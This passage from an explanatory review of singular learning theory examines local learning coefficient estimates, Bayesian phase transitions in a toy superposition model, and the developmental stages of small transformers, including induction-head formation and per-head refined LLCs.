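| Pentagon with a constant guess for the sixth feature | 8.5 | 0.06180 |
| Hexagon | 8.5 | 0.04819 |

The pentagon's loss comes mostly from the feature it leaves out. That feature is active in one input out of six, and the average of μ² is 1/3, so ignoring it adds 1/18, or 0.056, to the loss. The other five features together add only 0.013. In the hexagon, the arrows are closer together, and each feature adds about three times as much loss as each of those five. The hexagon's total loss is still lower because no feature is missing.

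The LLC at each of these critical points is half the number of directions that change the loss, because the loss grows quadratically in each of them. In the hexagon, the only free movement is to rotate the whole figure, which leaves 17 of the 18 directions constrained and gives an LLC of 8.5. The pentagon has three more free directions. Its sixth bias can take any negative value, and its sixth arrow can move in both dimensions as long as it stays short, since it then activates neither its own output nor any other. This leaves 14 constrained directions and an LLC of 7. Moving from the pentagon to the hexagon constrains the sixth arrow and bias, which raises the LLC by 3/2. A constant guess for the sixth feature also removes these three free directions, because it works only if the bias is exactly 1/12 and the arrow has length zero.

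### Predicting the switch

The pentagon is simpler and the hexagon more accurate, so the posterior should switch from one to the other as n grows. They have equal free energy when

nΔL + Δλ log n + Δc = 0

where each Δ is the hexagon's value minus the pentagon's. Here ΔL is −0.02055 and Δλ is 1.5. The constant c stands for the remaining terms of the free energy.

If Δc is zero, the equation becomes 0.02055n = 1.5 log n, and its solution is about 445 samples. Chen and colleagues predicted 601 because they included a constant from the prior, the probability that the learner gives each setting before seeing any data. Their prior was a normal distribution with variance 1 for every parameter. It lowers the log-probability of a setting w by ½‖w‖², and so favours small weights. This penalty is 6.38 for the hexagon, which has longer arrows and larger biases, and 3.62 for the pentagon. The difference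 of about 2.75 is their Δc, and

0.02055n = 1.5 log n + 2.75

gives 601.

This number is approximate because the constant used to calculate it is incomplete. Chen and colleagues assumed that the prior mattered most, so they left out the effects of how steeply the loss rises in the constrained directions and how much room there is in the free ones. Near 600 samples, each extra unit of Δc moves the crossing by about 55 samples, so an omitted contribution of 3 would move it by about 165.

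A bigger problem is how Chen and colleagues normalised the loss. Their stated probability model gives an input x a density proportional to exp(−½‖x − f(x, w)‖²). The loss in the free energy formula is the negative logarithm of this density, which is half the squared error plus a constant. But the losses in the table are full squared errors, as the loss of 1/18 for a missing feature confirms. The factor of ½ disappears in the step where they drop terms that do not depend on the parameters. Unlike an added constant, this factor affects the predicted crossing. Restoring it makes ΔL −0.01027 and moves the crossing to about 1,300 samples, or about 1,010 without the prior's contribution.

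### Sampling the posterior

To find where the switch actually happens, Chen and colleagues sampled the posterior at a range of dataset sizes. They generated ten datasets of each size. For each dataset, they ran six chains of a standard sampling algorithm and kept 3,000 samples in all. They sorted the samples by the number of corners in the outline of the arrows and the number of positive biases. This method can misclassify irregular figures, so they also grouped similar samples and inspected the groups by eye.

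The pentagon was the most common arrangement at 500 samples, but the hexagon overtook it between 600 and 700, close to the published prediction of 601. By 1,000 samples, the hexagon clearly dominated. The pentagon with a constant guess appeared throughout this range but was always rare. This also fits the formula, because the plain pentagon is favored at small n for its lower complexity, and the hexagon is favored at larger n for its lower loss.

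Versions of the model with fewer features also agreed with the theory. With four features, the square reproduces every input perfectly and dominates at all dataset sizes. With five, the formula predicts a switch from the square to the pentagon, and the samples show the same switch. A square with a constant guess for the fifth feature never dominates, as the formula predicts, even though it has a lower loss than the plain square.

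The significance of the agreement at 600 depends on the missing factor of ½. If the sampling program also used the full squared error, the calculation and the experiment match, and the prediction was a good one. If the program used the probability model as stated, the formula should have given 1,300, and the omitted constants would have to add up to about −6 to bring the crossing back to 650. An error in the write-up is the simpler explanation, but the published description isn't enough to confirm it. The sharpness of the switch could show which is right, because between 600 and 700 samples the odds in favour of the hexagon should grow about sixfold if the program used the full squared error and about twofold if it used the stated model.

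The experiment also covers a narrow range of sample sizes. Below 400, the posterior is so spread out that many draws from it resemble no particular polygon. At 4,000, it is so concentrated that most chains never leave the arrangement in which they start, so the proportions reflect the starting points. Chen and colleagues checked for both problems and found neither around the switch.

Even so, this is evidence that the free energy formula works at moderate sample sizes and that degeneracy matters. In a regular model with 18 parameters, the LLC would be 9 everywhere and the log n terms would cancel. With the same losses and prior, the hexagon would then take over at about 134 samples. However, the prediction uses only the simplest kind of degeneracy, in which the loss is constant in some directions and quadratic in the rest. Chen and colleagues note that for such points one can derive the formula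 by more elementary methods, without Watanabe's algebraic geometry. The pentagon and the hexagon therefore do not test SLT's predictions for more complicated singularities.

### Training by gradient descent

For the main SGD experiment, Chen and colleagues trained the six-feature model on 1,000 samples for 4,500 epochs (passes through the data), in batches of 20. They started each run at a square with a little random noise. This made the network more likely to pass through several high-loss arrangements, which gave them more transitions to observe. Even then, only about a quarter of the 30 random seeds produced a dynamical transition. Every 30 epochs, they estimated the LLC with 500 steps of SGLD.

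In Chen and colleagues' main example, the network at first represents three features, as a square with one dead corner, and makes constant guesses for the other two. It then represents four features and finally five, as a pentagon. The exact formula gives losses of 0.153, 0.104 and 0.069 for these three arrangements. Chen and colleagues estimated the LLC separately for each arrangement and got about 4.1, 5.8 and 7.7. Over training, the curves for the loss and the estimated LLC form what they call "opposing staircases", with the loss stepping down as the estimated LLC steps up.

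The researchers observed eight kinds of transition, and in each the loss fell while the estimated LLC rose. In a further experiment, they started 400 runs from samples of the posterior for a dataset of only 100 examples. The runs again spent most of their time on plateaus that matched the catalogued critical points, and the plateaus with lower loss had higher estimated LLCs.

The individual LLC estimates are less reliable than the overall pattern. With the standard sampling settings, the estimates at the most degenerate squares were negative because SGLD moved from the starting arrangement to one with a lower loss. Chen and colleagues kept these settings for the training curves because they couldn't know in advance which critical points a run would visit. They argued that the order of the estimates was still correct.

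For a more careful comparison, they chose the step size by hand for each group of critical points and discarded any chain that spent more than 5% of its samples below the starting loss. The resulting estimates were 7.7 for the pentagon, 9.0 for the hexagon and 9.9 for the pentagon with a constant guess. The exact values are 7, 8.5 and 8.5, so all three estimates are too high, and the last two differ when they should be equal. The standard deviations across chains were between 0.6 and 1.3. Many steps on the LLC staircase are only 1 or 2 units high, so any single step is weak evidence, and the stronger evidence is that the estimates rise repeatedly.

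We would also expect this rise from counting directions. In seven of the eight kinds of transition, the network starts to represent one more feature, and in the eighth it adds a constant guess. Either change fixes parameters that were previously free. The staircases therefore show that the estimator, which nobody designed for this model, can detect structure that researchers recognise independently. They don't by themselves show that training follows the Bayesian posterior.

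### The Bayesian antecedent hypothesis

Chen and colleagues proposed a more specific link, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, whenever SGD moves a network from one arrangement to another, there is also a Bayesian phase transition between the same two arrangements at some number of samples. This Bayesian transition is the "antecedent" of the dynamical one.

The hypothesis allows for Bayesian transitions that never occur during training. This can happen when the two arrangements are far apart or a region of high loss separates them. For example, Chen and colleagues predicted the switch from pentagon to hexagon and confirmed it by sampling, but they never saw it in an SGD run. They suggested that it may be possible but very unlikely at any given step.

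This is consistent with the hypothesis, but it shows how much SGD can differ from Bayesian learning. At 1,000 samples, most of the posterior is on hexagons. Networks that started near a square and trained by SGD on 1,000 samples ended up as pentagons or squares, so their final shapes could not have been predicted from where the posterior concentrates.

Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, offer one way to reconcile the two. They model SGD late in training as diffusion through a porous material, in which some regions are hard to reach. Under reasonable training settings, they argue, SGD settles into a modified version of the posterior that accounts for local accessibility. This could explain why a network stays at a pentagon when the hexagon has more posterior weight. But their result describes the distribution SGD eventually settles into, whereas the antecedent hypothesis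 is about the jumps before it settles.

A clear counterexample to the hypothesis would be a transition in which both the loss and the LLC fell, which would be unusual. Murfet explained in a forum comment that, with enough samples, the only real obstacle to a Bayesian antecedent is that the LLC must be higher after the transition than before. If the loss falls and the LLC rises, the free energies of the two phases must cross at some number of samples. Chen and colleagues found no transition in which both fell, but one was unlikely in a model where nearly every transition adds a feature.

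An antecedent can also be a minor event. Chen and colleagues count a Bayesian transition whenever two arrangements swap places in the order of posterior weight, even if a third has far more weight than either. One of their SGD transitions goes from the pentagon to the pentagon with a constant guess. With their losses and constants, these two swap places at about 1,600 samples, when the hexagon already outweighs the plain pentagon by a factor of more than 100 million. A Bayesian learner would therefore almost never be at either pentagon when the antecedent happened.

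For two of the eight transitions, Chen and colleagues could not tell whether there was an antecedent. Both are between squares with several dead corners, and the predicted crossings occur at so few samples that a slight change in the LLC or the constants could remove them. They had no exact LLC for any square in the six-feature model. At a square, the second derivatives of the loss depend on the direction of approach, so the usual calculation doesn't give a single answer. Even in the four-feature model, it gives 4, 4.5, 5 or 5.5. Both LLCs are known exactly for only one transition seen in SGD, the one between the two kinds of pentagon.

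The hypothesis also implies that if a run passes through several transitions, and their antecedents occur in the same order as the number of samples grows, each transition should reduce the loss by less per unit of added LLC than the one before. In the run from three features to five, the estimates give reductions of about 0.029 and then 0.018 per unit. Using the pentagon's exact LLC of 7 instead of the estimate makes the second reduction about 0.029 too, almost equal to the first. The data do not violate the condition, but the LLC estimates are too noisy to test it well.

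### Attempts to repeat and extend the work

Neubauer and Assis took up the toy model as a starter project suggested by Timaeus. They report reproducing the results of Chen and colleagues, then training 4,000 models at ten levels of sparsity. At each level, they ran 200 seeds from a noisy square and 200 from the hexagon that is best when only one feature is active. The models' losses again clustered around particular values, and models with lower loss generally had a higher estimated LLC. These results extend the pattern well beyond the limit in which Chen and colleagues derived their formula.

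Their runs also support the observation that SGD seldom turns a square into a hexagon. At sparsities of 0.964 and above, the best solution is a hexagon, but networks that started as squares seldom became one. Many had dead features that never recovered. Hexagons appeared more often in a few trials with a larger step size of 0.05, which suggests that the transition is possible but difficult.

Unlike Chen and colleagues, Neubauer and Assis used features that are either 0 or 1, so their best hexagon has arrows of length √2 and biases of −1. When one feature is active, its output is 2 − 1 = 1, its neighbours' outputs are 1 − 1 = 0, and the loss is exactly zero. The hexagon of Chen and colleagues can't reach zero loss because it has to reproduce any value between 0 and 1. Neubauer and Assis's results therefore support the general relation between loss and LLC, but can't be used to check the numbers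 7, 8.5 or 601.

*Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* tested whether free energy can predict how long a transition takes, a question Chen and colleagues had left open. The idea came from chemistry, where the rate of a reaction depends exponentially on an energy. Lakkapragada trained 60 toy models for 4,500 iterations and compared the time between transitions with the change in free energy. The fitted line sloped in the opposite direction from the one predicted. The slope reversed when Lakkapragada identified transitions with a cruder method that didn't smooth the loss curve. Lakkapragada judged the experiment inconclusive.

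A clear failure would have been only weak evidence against SLT, because its formula does not give the speed of SGD. In chemistry, the rate of a reaction depends on the height of the barrier between two states, but Lakkapragada measured only the analogue of the difference between the states. The sensitivity to the detection method is more worrying. Chen and colleagues could identify each plateau by comparing it with a catalogue of known polygons. Without such a catalogue, even the number of transitions in a run depends on how the researcher smooths the curve.

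The most critical replication appeared on a forum in May 2026. It used a toy model with a two-dimensional hidden layer at a sparsity of 0.7 to test for a jump in the effective rank of the weight matrix, a measure of how evenly the arrows use the two dimensions. In a clean case, the effective rank stays near 1.81, then jumps to 2.00. Only about a quarter of 20 seeds showed this. In those runs, the estimated LLC was higher at the jump than at randomly chosen moments in the same run. But the features had emerged much earlier, around step 700, so the higher LLC reflected the later jump in rank.

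The replication also included a control at a sparsity of 0.3, where the network keeps just two features and no superposition forms. The LLC drifted about three times as much over training there as it did at a sparsity of 0.7, although it should have drifted little if its movement were a sign that superposition was forming. The replication concluded that LLC drift mostly reflects general changes during training, and that the LLC is useful only alongside other measures.

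The result for the seeds is consistent with what Chen and colleagues reported. They also saw transitions in only about a quarter of their runs, and they had chosen a starting point that made transitions more likely. They never claimed that most runs have one. But their published plots show only the runs with transitions, so a reader could easily think the staircases are typical.

The replication also looked for a different event, a change in effective rank. Any regular polygon spreads its arrows evenly over the two dimensions, so a square and a pentagon both have an effective rank of 2. A network could therefore go from one to the other, the clearest transition in the original work, without changing its final effective rank. At a sparsity of 0.7, several features are often active at once, so the exact loss formula and the catalogue of critical points do not apply. The replication also did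 not sample the posterior over different dataset sizes, so it provides no evidence about the switch from pentagon to hexagon.

The control at a sparsity of 0.3 is a more serious challenge, but it also has weaknesses. A network that forms no superposition still learns to represent two features, which fixes parameters that were free before, so under SLT we would expect the LLC to change. Comparing the size of the change across sparsities is also risky, because changing the sparsity changes the loss landscape and the sampler's behaviour. Neubauer and Assis warn against interpreting absolute LLC values in this model and advise comparing them only within one level of sparsity.

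But the control shows that a large rise in the LLC is not enough to infer that superposition or some other particular structure is forming in an unfamiliar network. Chen and colleagues could interpret their staircases because they already knew which polygon corresponded to each step.

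## What did the induction-head experiments show?

Induction heads were a harder test because nobody has catalogued the critical points of a language model. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer on text and used the LLC curve alone to divide its training into five stages. An induction circuit formed over two of those stages. In the toy model, the LLC had risen at every transition, but in the transformer it fell slightly during the stage when the previous-token heads formed. In a second experiment, it fell much further while the model kept improving.

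### A model small enough to follow closely

Hoogland and colleagues modelled their network on the two-layer attention-only transformers in which Anthropic had found induction heads. Each layer has eight attention heads, and the network represents each token as 256 numbers. It has 3.36 million parameters, about three quarters of which convert tokens into lists of numbers and back. The vocabulary is 5,000 tokens, a tenth of the usual size. They trained the network on about 5 billion tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text.

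The researchers trained the network for 50,000 steps and saved it every ten steps, though they mostly analysed every tenth checkpoint. This let them follow training in much finer detail than Olsson and colleagues could with the 15 or so snapshots they had for their full-scale models.

At each checkpoint, the researchers estimated the LLC with 20 SGLD chains of 200 steps each. They reused the same batches and random noise for every checkpoint so that differences between the estimates would reflect changes in the network rather than chance in the sampling. The estimates for the main run took about 200 GPU hours, while training the network took about six.

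The LLC estimator multiplies the average rise in loss by nβ, which was 21.7 here. An estimate of 100, which is typical of these runs, therefore means that the sampled networks had an average loss about 4.6 nats above that of the checkpoint. All five stages of training together lowered the loss by only about 4.5 nats. If the published settings are right, the estimates describe a wide region around each checkpoint rather than the vanishingly small neighbourhood in the definition of the LLC. They can still be useful for comparing checkpoints, which is how Hoogland and colleagues used them, but one can't treat them as values of the theoretical LLC.

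### How the LLC curve sets the boundaries

Hoogland and colleagues based the stages on Bayesian phase transitions, in which the posterior shifts from one kind of solution to another. If SGD also moves between distinct kinds of solution, the LLC should level off when the network reaches a new one. They therefore looked for plateaus in the LLC curve and treated the stretches between them as developmental stages.

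They did this in three steps:

1. Fit a smooth curve to the LLC estimates, using a standard statistical method called a Gaussian process.
2. Calculate the slope of this curve against the logarithm of the training step, because the LLC changes more slowly as training goes on.
3. Put a boundary wherever the slope is zero. If the curve slows down without quite stopping, put a boundary where the slope is smallest, provided that it is below a chosen tolerance.

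The procedure needs no further judgement once someone has chosen the settings, but Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on the spacing of the checkpoints, the amount of smoothing and the tolerance. The tolerance matters for two of the four boundaries in the language model because the LLC rises both before and after them, so its slope need not reach zero there.

The other two boundaries are a peak and a trough. Any smooth curve that rises, falls and rises again has both, whether or not anything important happens there. So evidence that stages exist has to come from other measurements of the network, not from the fact that the method finds them.

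There is also a gap in the theory, because the LLC is defined at a minimum of the loss and a network in mid-training is not at one. A post that accompanied the paper, *Stagewise Development in Neural Networks*, calls this use of the LLC a "slight sleight of hand", since the gradients never come close to zero. Its working hypothesis is that the network is at a critical point for some part of the data, and that the LLC curve reflects this. Hoogland and colleagues leave the question open, but report that the estimates were stable throughout training as long as the penalty kept the samples close enough to the checkpoint.

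### What the network learned in each stage

Hoogland and colleagues labelled the stages LM1 to LM5 and searched for changes in the network that could explain them.

| Stage | Training steps | Change in loss | Change in LLC | Main change found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Predicts from the current token |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Uses position and learns common short sequences |
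| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Previous-token heads take shape |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads form and in-context learning improves |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | None |

The evidence for LM1 is a bigram score. A bigram is a pair of neighbouring tokens, and bigram frequencies measure how often each token follows another in the training data. The score is the cross-entropy between these frequencies and the network's predictions, averaged over 5,000 positions in the text. A lower score means the predictions are closer to those based only on the current token and the bigram frequencies. The score was lowest around the end of LM1. According to the accompanying post, the network's predictions were then about 0.3 nats from the bigram frequencies.

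In LM2 the network began to use the positions of tokens. Hoogland and colleagues tested this by setting the parameters that encode position to zero and measuring the loss again. This made almost no difference until the end of LM1, but made the predictions worse after that.

The network also got better at common sequences of three and four tokens. To find such sequences, the researchers took entries from the much larger vocabulary of GPT-2, an earlier language model, and split them into the tokens of their own model. For example, "Linux" becomes "L", "in" and "ux". The n-gram score is the network's ordinary loss at the nth token of a text divided by its loss on the last token of 1,000 common sequences of length n. Without this division, any general improvement in the use of context would look like knowledge of these particular sequences. The scores for three and four tokens rose sharply in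 LM2.

The induction circuit formed during the next two stages, LM3 and LM4. The previous-token score measures how much a head attends to the preceding token in random sequences. It rose through both stages for two heads in the first layer. The prefix-matching score measures how much a head, when a token appears for the second time, attends to the token that followed its first appearance. This score rose in LM4 for two heads in the second layer. The in-context learning score, which is the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th, fell in the same stage, so the network was making better use of earlier text.

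The appendix describes the prefix-matching score as attention to the earlier copy of the same token. This is probably a mistake, since induction heads attend to the token after that copy.

Two of these measures, the prefix-matching score and the in-context learning score, came from Olsson and colleagues. A third, the composition score, came from an earlier Anthropic paper, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). It compares the weights of two heads to measure how strongly the later head reads from the directions the earlier one writes to. The future induction heads began to compose with first-layer heads near the start of LM2, before their own attention patterns had visibly changed. In LM3 and LM4 they kept composing with the two previous-token heads, while their composition with other first-layer heads weakened.

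Hoogland and colleagues cite no source for the previous-token score, but Anthropic had already described the kind of head it detects. Hoogland and colleagues defined the bigram and n-gram scores themselves, though Anthropic's earlier work suggested what to expect from them. Its researchers had found that models without attention layers learn bigrams and that one-layer models learn to combine the current token with an earlier one. Hoogland and colleagues saw a similar order within a single training run.

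The interpretation of LM4 is fairly secure because several of these borrowed measures changed together, and they concern a mechanism that researchers understand from the weights. But Hoogland and colleagues could tell from the LLC curve only that something had changed and roughly when. They had to know about induction heads already to identify the change.

The composition scores also show that parts of the circuit started to connect thousands of steps before the boundary between LM2 and LM3. The stages are therefore better seen as periods in which one development dominated than as separate steps in building a circuit.

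### The stages that fit poorly

The LLC estimate fell by 1.57 during LM3, although one would expect a new mechanism to add constraints and so raise the LLC. The drop is small, equivalent to about 0.07 nats in the average loss of the samples relative to the checkpoint. It is unlikely to be pure noise, however, because the same stage appeared in every run the researchers examined.

*Stagewise Development in Neural Networks* distinguishes two types of stage. In type A the LLC rises, which the post associates with new structure. In type B it falls, which the post links to compression, as the network discards information it doesn't need. Under this scheme LM3 should be a period of compression, but the clearest change anyone found was the growth of previous-token heads. The post says that LM3 "remains mysterious". The journal version suggests that interaction between heads may be responsible and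 recommends studying the stage further.

This interpretation is also hard to test, because if a rise means construction and a fall means compression, either result can seem to confirm it. A fall would be evidence of compression only if another measurement also showed compression, and in LM3 none did.

LM5 has the opposite problem, since it is a stage with no known development to match. It covers two thirds of the training run. The post labels it "final convergence", which is a little misleading, because the network was evidently still learning a good deal. The loss fell by 0.34 nats, nearly as much as in LM4. Either this learning consisted of many small improvements or the researchers' measures missed it. Hoogland and colleagues expect only large changes, such as the arrival of in-context learning, to produce separate plateaus in the LLC of the whole network.

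All of the five stages except LM3 resemble Bayesian phase transitions in that they meet the condition from the toy model, a falling loss with a rising LLC. While the work was under way, Murfet wrote in a forum comment that such transitions were not yet established outside toy networks, and that the group planned to look for them by comparing estimated LLCs in larger systems, including ones with induction heads.

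The toy model's other condition, that loss drops less per unit of added LLC at each successive transition, is also only partly met. Calculated from the table, the drop is 0.088 nats per unit for LM1, 0.054 for LM2 and 0.046 for LM4, as the condition requires, but it rises to 0.19 for LM5. Neither mismatch refutes SLT, because the stage boundaries are not known to be critical points and the estimates are especially noisy late in training. For the same reasons, the stages that do satisfy the conditions provide little support for SLT.

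### Other runs and a one-layer model

Hoogland and colleagues trained the model with five seeds, which changed the starting parameters and the order of batches. The LLC curve showed LM1 to LM4 every time. In three of the five runs, the procedure divided LM5 further. The early pattern is therefore reproducible across seeds, though it might still depend on the architecture, data or tokenizer. The researchers suspect their small vocabulary made the plateau after LM1 more prominent, because each bigram appears more often when there are fewer kinds of token.

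A one-layer model, which cannot form an ordinary induction circuit, developed very similarly to the two-layer model early in training. At step 900, both models reached a minimum in their bigram scores, began to benefit from positional information, and started to improve on their n-gram scores.

The LLC curve was less similar. In the one-layer model, the estimated LLC had already peaked at around step 400 and then fallen, so step 900 was the second boundary. Hoogland and colleagues did not investigate the fall closely, but they noted that it came just before a bump in the loss, as the fall in LM3 does in the two-layer model. An induction circuit can't have caused the fall in the one-layer model, which is a reason to be careful about linking the similar fall in LM3 to previous-token heads, even though the two happened together.

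The post presents many of the stages as hidden from the loss. In the interview with Filan, Murfet said that they were mostly not visible in the loss curve. When Filan replied that they were a little visible, Murfet agreed and compared them to the bump that Olsson and colleagues had seen, but said that interpreting such small bumps without other evidence would be like reading tea leaves. That seems fair, since the loss curve contains some of the information and the LLC helps decide which irregularities to take seriously.

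The first version of the paper, titled *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*, used a second method alongside the LLC. The researchers recorded the network's outputs on a fixed set of texts at each checkpoint and reduced them to a few dimensions, which preserved about 70% of the variance. During training, the reduced outputs traced a curve whose turning points might mark the ends of stages. Olsson and colleagues had earlier reduced their models' losses on individual tokens in much the same way. Because a random walk can produce similar curves, the researchers accepted a turning point only if it appeared consistently from several angles. They removed this material from the 2025 journal version and developed it in a separate paper, so the published argument rests mainly on the LLC.

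### A second setting: linear regression

The other experiment used a transformer with 51,717 parameters, two layers and four attention heads per layer. Unlike the language model, it had MLPs. Its task was to work out a linear rule from examples.

Each sequence contains eight pairs of an input x and an output y. The input is a list of four random numbers, and

y = t · x + noise

where t is a hidden list of four weights. Every sequence has a new t. To predict y well, the network has to infer t from the earlier pairs in the sequence, which makes this a controlled form of in-context learning. Four pairs would be enough to determine t exactly if there were no noise, and further pairs help to average the noise out.

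Training lasted 500,000 steps, with 256 new sequences at each step. The LLC curve again gave five stages.

| Stage | Training steps | Change in loss | Change in LLC | Main change found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LR1 | 0–1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | Ignores the examples and predicts about zero |
| LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | Learns from the examples |
| LR3 | 40,000–126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | Many weights shrink to zero; unusually large inputs cause more errors |
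| LR4 | 126,000–320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | The shrinking spreads to earlier layers |
| LR5 | 320,000–500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | None |

The first two stages resemble the language model's development. A network that can't use the examples does best by predicting zero, the average t, just as a language model that uses only the current token does best by predicting from bigram frequencies. In LR2 the network learned to use the examples, and its LLC rose steeply.

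After that, the LLC fell by 12.3 and then by 44.1, while the loss kept falling slightly. These changes are much larger than the one in LM3. Repeating the estimates with different sampling noise changed them by only about 4 on average, and all five training runs showed the same stages with little variation, so the fall in the estimates is clearly not noise.

### Why the LLC might fall

Hoogland and colleagues looked for parts of the network that had become simpler and found several. The most striking example was layer normalisation, which rescales a list of activations to a standard size and then multiplies each entry by a learned weight. In LR3 and LR4, a large fraction of these weights in the final layer went to zero, so the network's prediction came to depend on only a few of its 64 dimensions.

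This could lower the LLC because parameters that affect the output only through the ignored dimensions can change without changing the loss. Each quadratic direction contributes 1/2 to the LLC, so a fall of 44.1 corresponds to about 88 freed directions, a modest number in a network with more than 50,000 parameters.

The network showed other signs of simplification. The parts that encode inputs and positions lost some of their effective dimensions. Some attention heads came to attend to fixed positions regardless of what the sequence contained, which can make the information at other positions irrelevant to those heads. This happened without weight decay or any other explicit pressure towards small weights, so it must come from how the architecture and the training procedure interact.

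The explanation is plausible but incomplete. A weight close to zero still constrains the parameters behind it, and nobody knows how small it must be before it stops affecting the LLC estimate. Hoogland and colleagues also don't know how much of the LLC's fall these changes explain. Some of the changes started before the LLC peaked. The network's encoding of its inputs began to lose a dimension late in LR2, when the LLC was still rising, though more slowly.

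In LR3 and LR4 the network becomes more accurate and less complex, without the trade-off between accuracy and simplicity seen in the toy model. Both leading terms of the free energy fall, so the later network is better at every sample size.

SLT can explain why a Bayesian learner would prefer the simplified network, but not why the network was more complex first. Hoogland and colleagues point out that an ideal Bayesian learner would not concentrate on the less degenerate solution and then abandon it for an equally accurate, more degenerate one. SGD seems to find an accurate but needlessly complicated solution and simplify it later. Hoogland and colleagues call a full theoretical account of such stages an open problem, and note that theories in which networks learn increasingly complex approximations don't account for them either.

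The researchers identified LR3 and LR4 from plateaus in an estimated curve, so it is too early to call these stages counterexamples to the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. They would be counterexamples, of a kind nobody found in the toy model, if they were moves between true critical points. Still, the hypothesis can't serve as a general description of training until someone explains these stages.

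During LR3, the network improved slightly on typical sequences but got worse on sequences with unusually large inputs. The training loss barely reflects this decline because such inputs are very rare in training. The decline matches the stage only approximately, since it was clearest between about 75,000 and 130,000 steps, well after LR3 had begun.

### Comparison with the Hessian

Hoogland and colleagues also tracked two measures of curvature for the linear regression network: the Hessian's largest eigenvalue and its trace (the sum of all its eigenvalues). In the first part of LR2, curvature and the LLC rose together. From about 20,000 steps, curvature fell while the LLC kept rising. Both fell for much of LR3, but at about 120,000 steps curvature began to rise and the LLC did not. The Hessian measures revealed one of the four stage boundaries.

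This shows that the LLC estimates measured something other than average or maximum curvature. The Hessian may still contain the relevant information, though. The steepest directions dominate both its trace and its largest eigenvalue, whereas the LLC is closer to a count of all the directions that matter. A fairer comparison would use the full set of eigenvalues, as Ji and colleagues later did for Pythia-1B.

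The ordinary loss curve also did better than the Hessian measures here. It clearly shows the boundaries between LR1 and LR2 and between LR2 and LR3. The LLC added the boundaries on either side of LR4, the stage in which the LLC fell the most.

### Coincidence and cause

The experiments support the claim that large changes in the estimated LLC happened at roughly the same time as changes in the networks' behavior and internal structure. The match was good for bigrams and induction heads, and weaker elsewhere. Hoogland and colleagues judged it by comparing curves, without a statistical test of how often randomly placed boundaries would fall near some notable change. With this many measures, a few matches by chance would be unsurprising, although the coordinated changes in LM4 are harder to dismiss.

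*Stagewise Development in Neural Networks* makes the stronger claim that the existence of stages in realistic transformers validates a major prediction of SLT. The experiments do not establish this, because they neither sampled a posterior at different dataset sizes nor predicted when a stage would end. Murfet told Filan that the step from Bayesian learning to SGD still has no rigorous justification. The journal version describes the results more cautiously, as "suggestive evidence" of a link between degeneracy and development.

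The experiments can't show that changes in degeneracy cause structure to form. The LLC depends on the parameters and the data, and so does any circuit in the network. When training changes the parameters enough to build an induction head, we would expect the LLC to change too, whether or not degeneracy influenced the path SGD took.

Olsson and colleagues made induction heads form earlier by altering the architecture, and the same change could be used to test the LLC. If the boundaries around LM4 moved with the induction heads, the case that the boundaries reflect that circuit would be much stronger. But to show that degeneracy guides development, researchers would have to change the degeneracy of the available solutions while keeping their accuracy the same, and see whether the network learned something different.

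## Has the theory found structure that Anthropic had not already described?

Methods based on SLT have found at least two things in a small language model that Anthropic had not described. One is a circuit in which attention heads in different layers work together to close nested brackets. The other is an orderly response to long runs of spaces, which was unexpected and is still unexplained. Most of the other findings are rediscoveries. They reveal more about the methods than about networks, but they were useful as checks, since a method that misses induction heads is unlikely to find anything subtler.

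Much of this work uses the same two-layer attention-only transformer of about 3 million parameters, whose LLC curve had shown five developmental stages.

### An LLC for each attention head

The LLC of a whole network can't show which part of it is changing. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* therefore introduced refined LLCs, which restrict the calculation to some of the weights, to a chosen dataset, or both. To refine by weights, one freezes everything outside a single head and asks how much room that head's own parameters have. To refine by data, one measures the loss on something other than the training text, such as computer code. The estimator is otherwise the same as before:

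λ̂ = nβ(E[L′(u*, v)] − L′(u*, v*))

Here v is the head's parameters, u* are the frozen parameters, and L′ is the loss on the chosen data. SGLD updates only v.

The researchers followed this quantity for all 16 heads through training. The curves began much alike and then diverged. K-means, a standard algorithm for grouping similar curves, sorted them into groups that matched the heads' functions: two previous-token heads, two induction heads, one head that attends almost entirely to the current token, and 11 "multigram" heads, which help predict common sequences of several tokens. Sorting the heads with confidence required the whole curves, not just the final values.

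Anthropic's scores had already identified the previous-token and induction heads. For the others, the researchers devised a test in which they replaced a head's output with its average (a mean ablation), collected the 1,000 tokens whose predictions worsened most, and checked what patterns those tokens followed. "Multigram head" is partly a leftover category, because it covers every head that didn't fit another type. The match is therefore a rediscovery for the heads Anthropic had shown how to recognise, and a looser agreement for the rest.

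Estimating LLCs on different kinds of data gave a more specific result. Code is full of repeated names and syntax, so the researchers expected induction heads to have higher LLCs on code than on ordinary text, and multigram heads to have lower ones. The estimates matched both predictions. They also separated the two induction heads, which had almost identical LLCs on ordinary text. One had a much higher LLC on code, and ablating it harmed predictions most on repeated sequences with punctuation and special characters. The LLC curves suggested that this head formed several thousand steps after the other, and ablating each head in turn supported that. Anthropic had described induction heads as a general type, so the division of labour between these two is a new finding, though a modest one.

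### The multigram circuit

Anthropic's researchers had shown that a single head can predict a "skip-trigram", a pattern of three tokens with a gap in it. Longer patterns might need heads in different layers to work together. If so, the heads should start working together around the third developmental stage, when the two-layer model starts to behave differently from a one-layer model.

To look for it, the researchers trained a one-layer transformer and used its predictions as the data for a refined LLC. A one-layer model can predict only fairly simple patterns, so this LLC should reflect how much information a head holds about those patterns. From about the third stage, it fell relative to the ordinary refined LLC in every head. It fell especially far in the first layer's multigram heads, which was surprising because ablations indicated that these heads mainly predicted multigrams throughout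 training.

The researchers guessed that the first-layer heads were giving up simple patterns in order to support heads in the second layer. They tested this in ways that did not involve the LLC:

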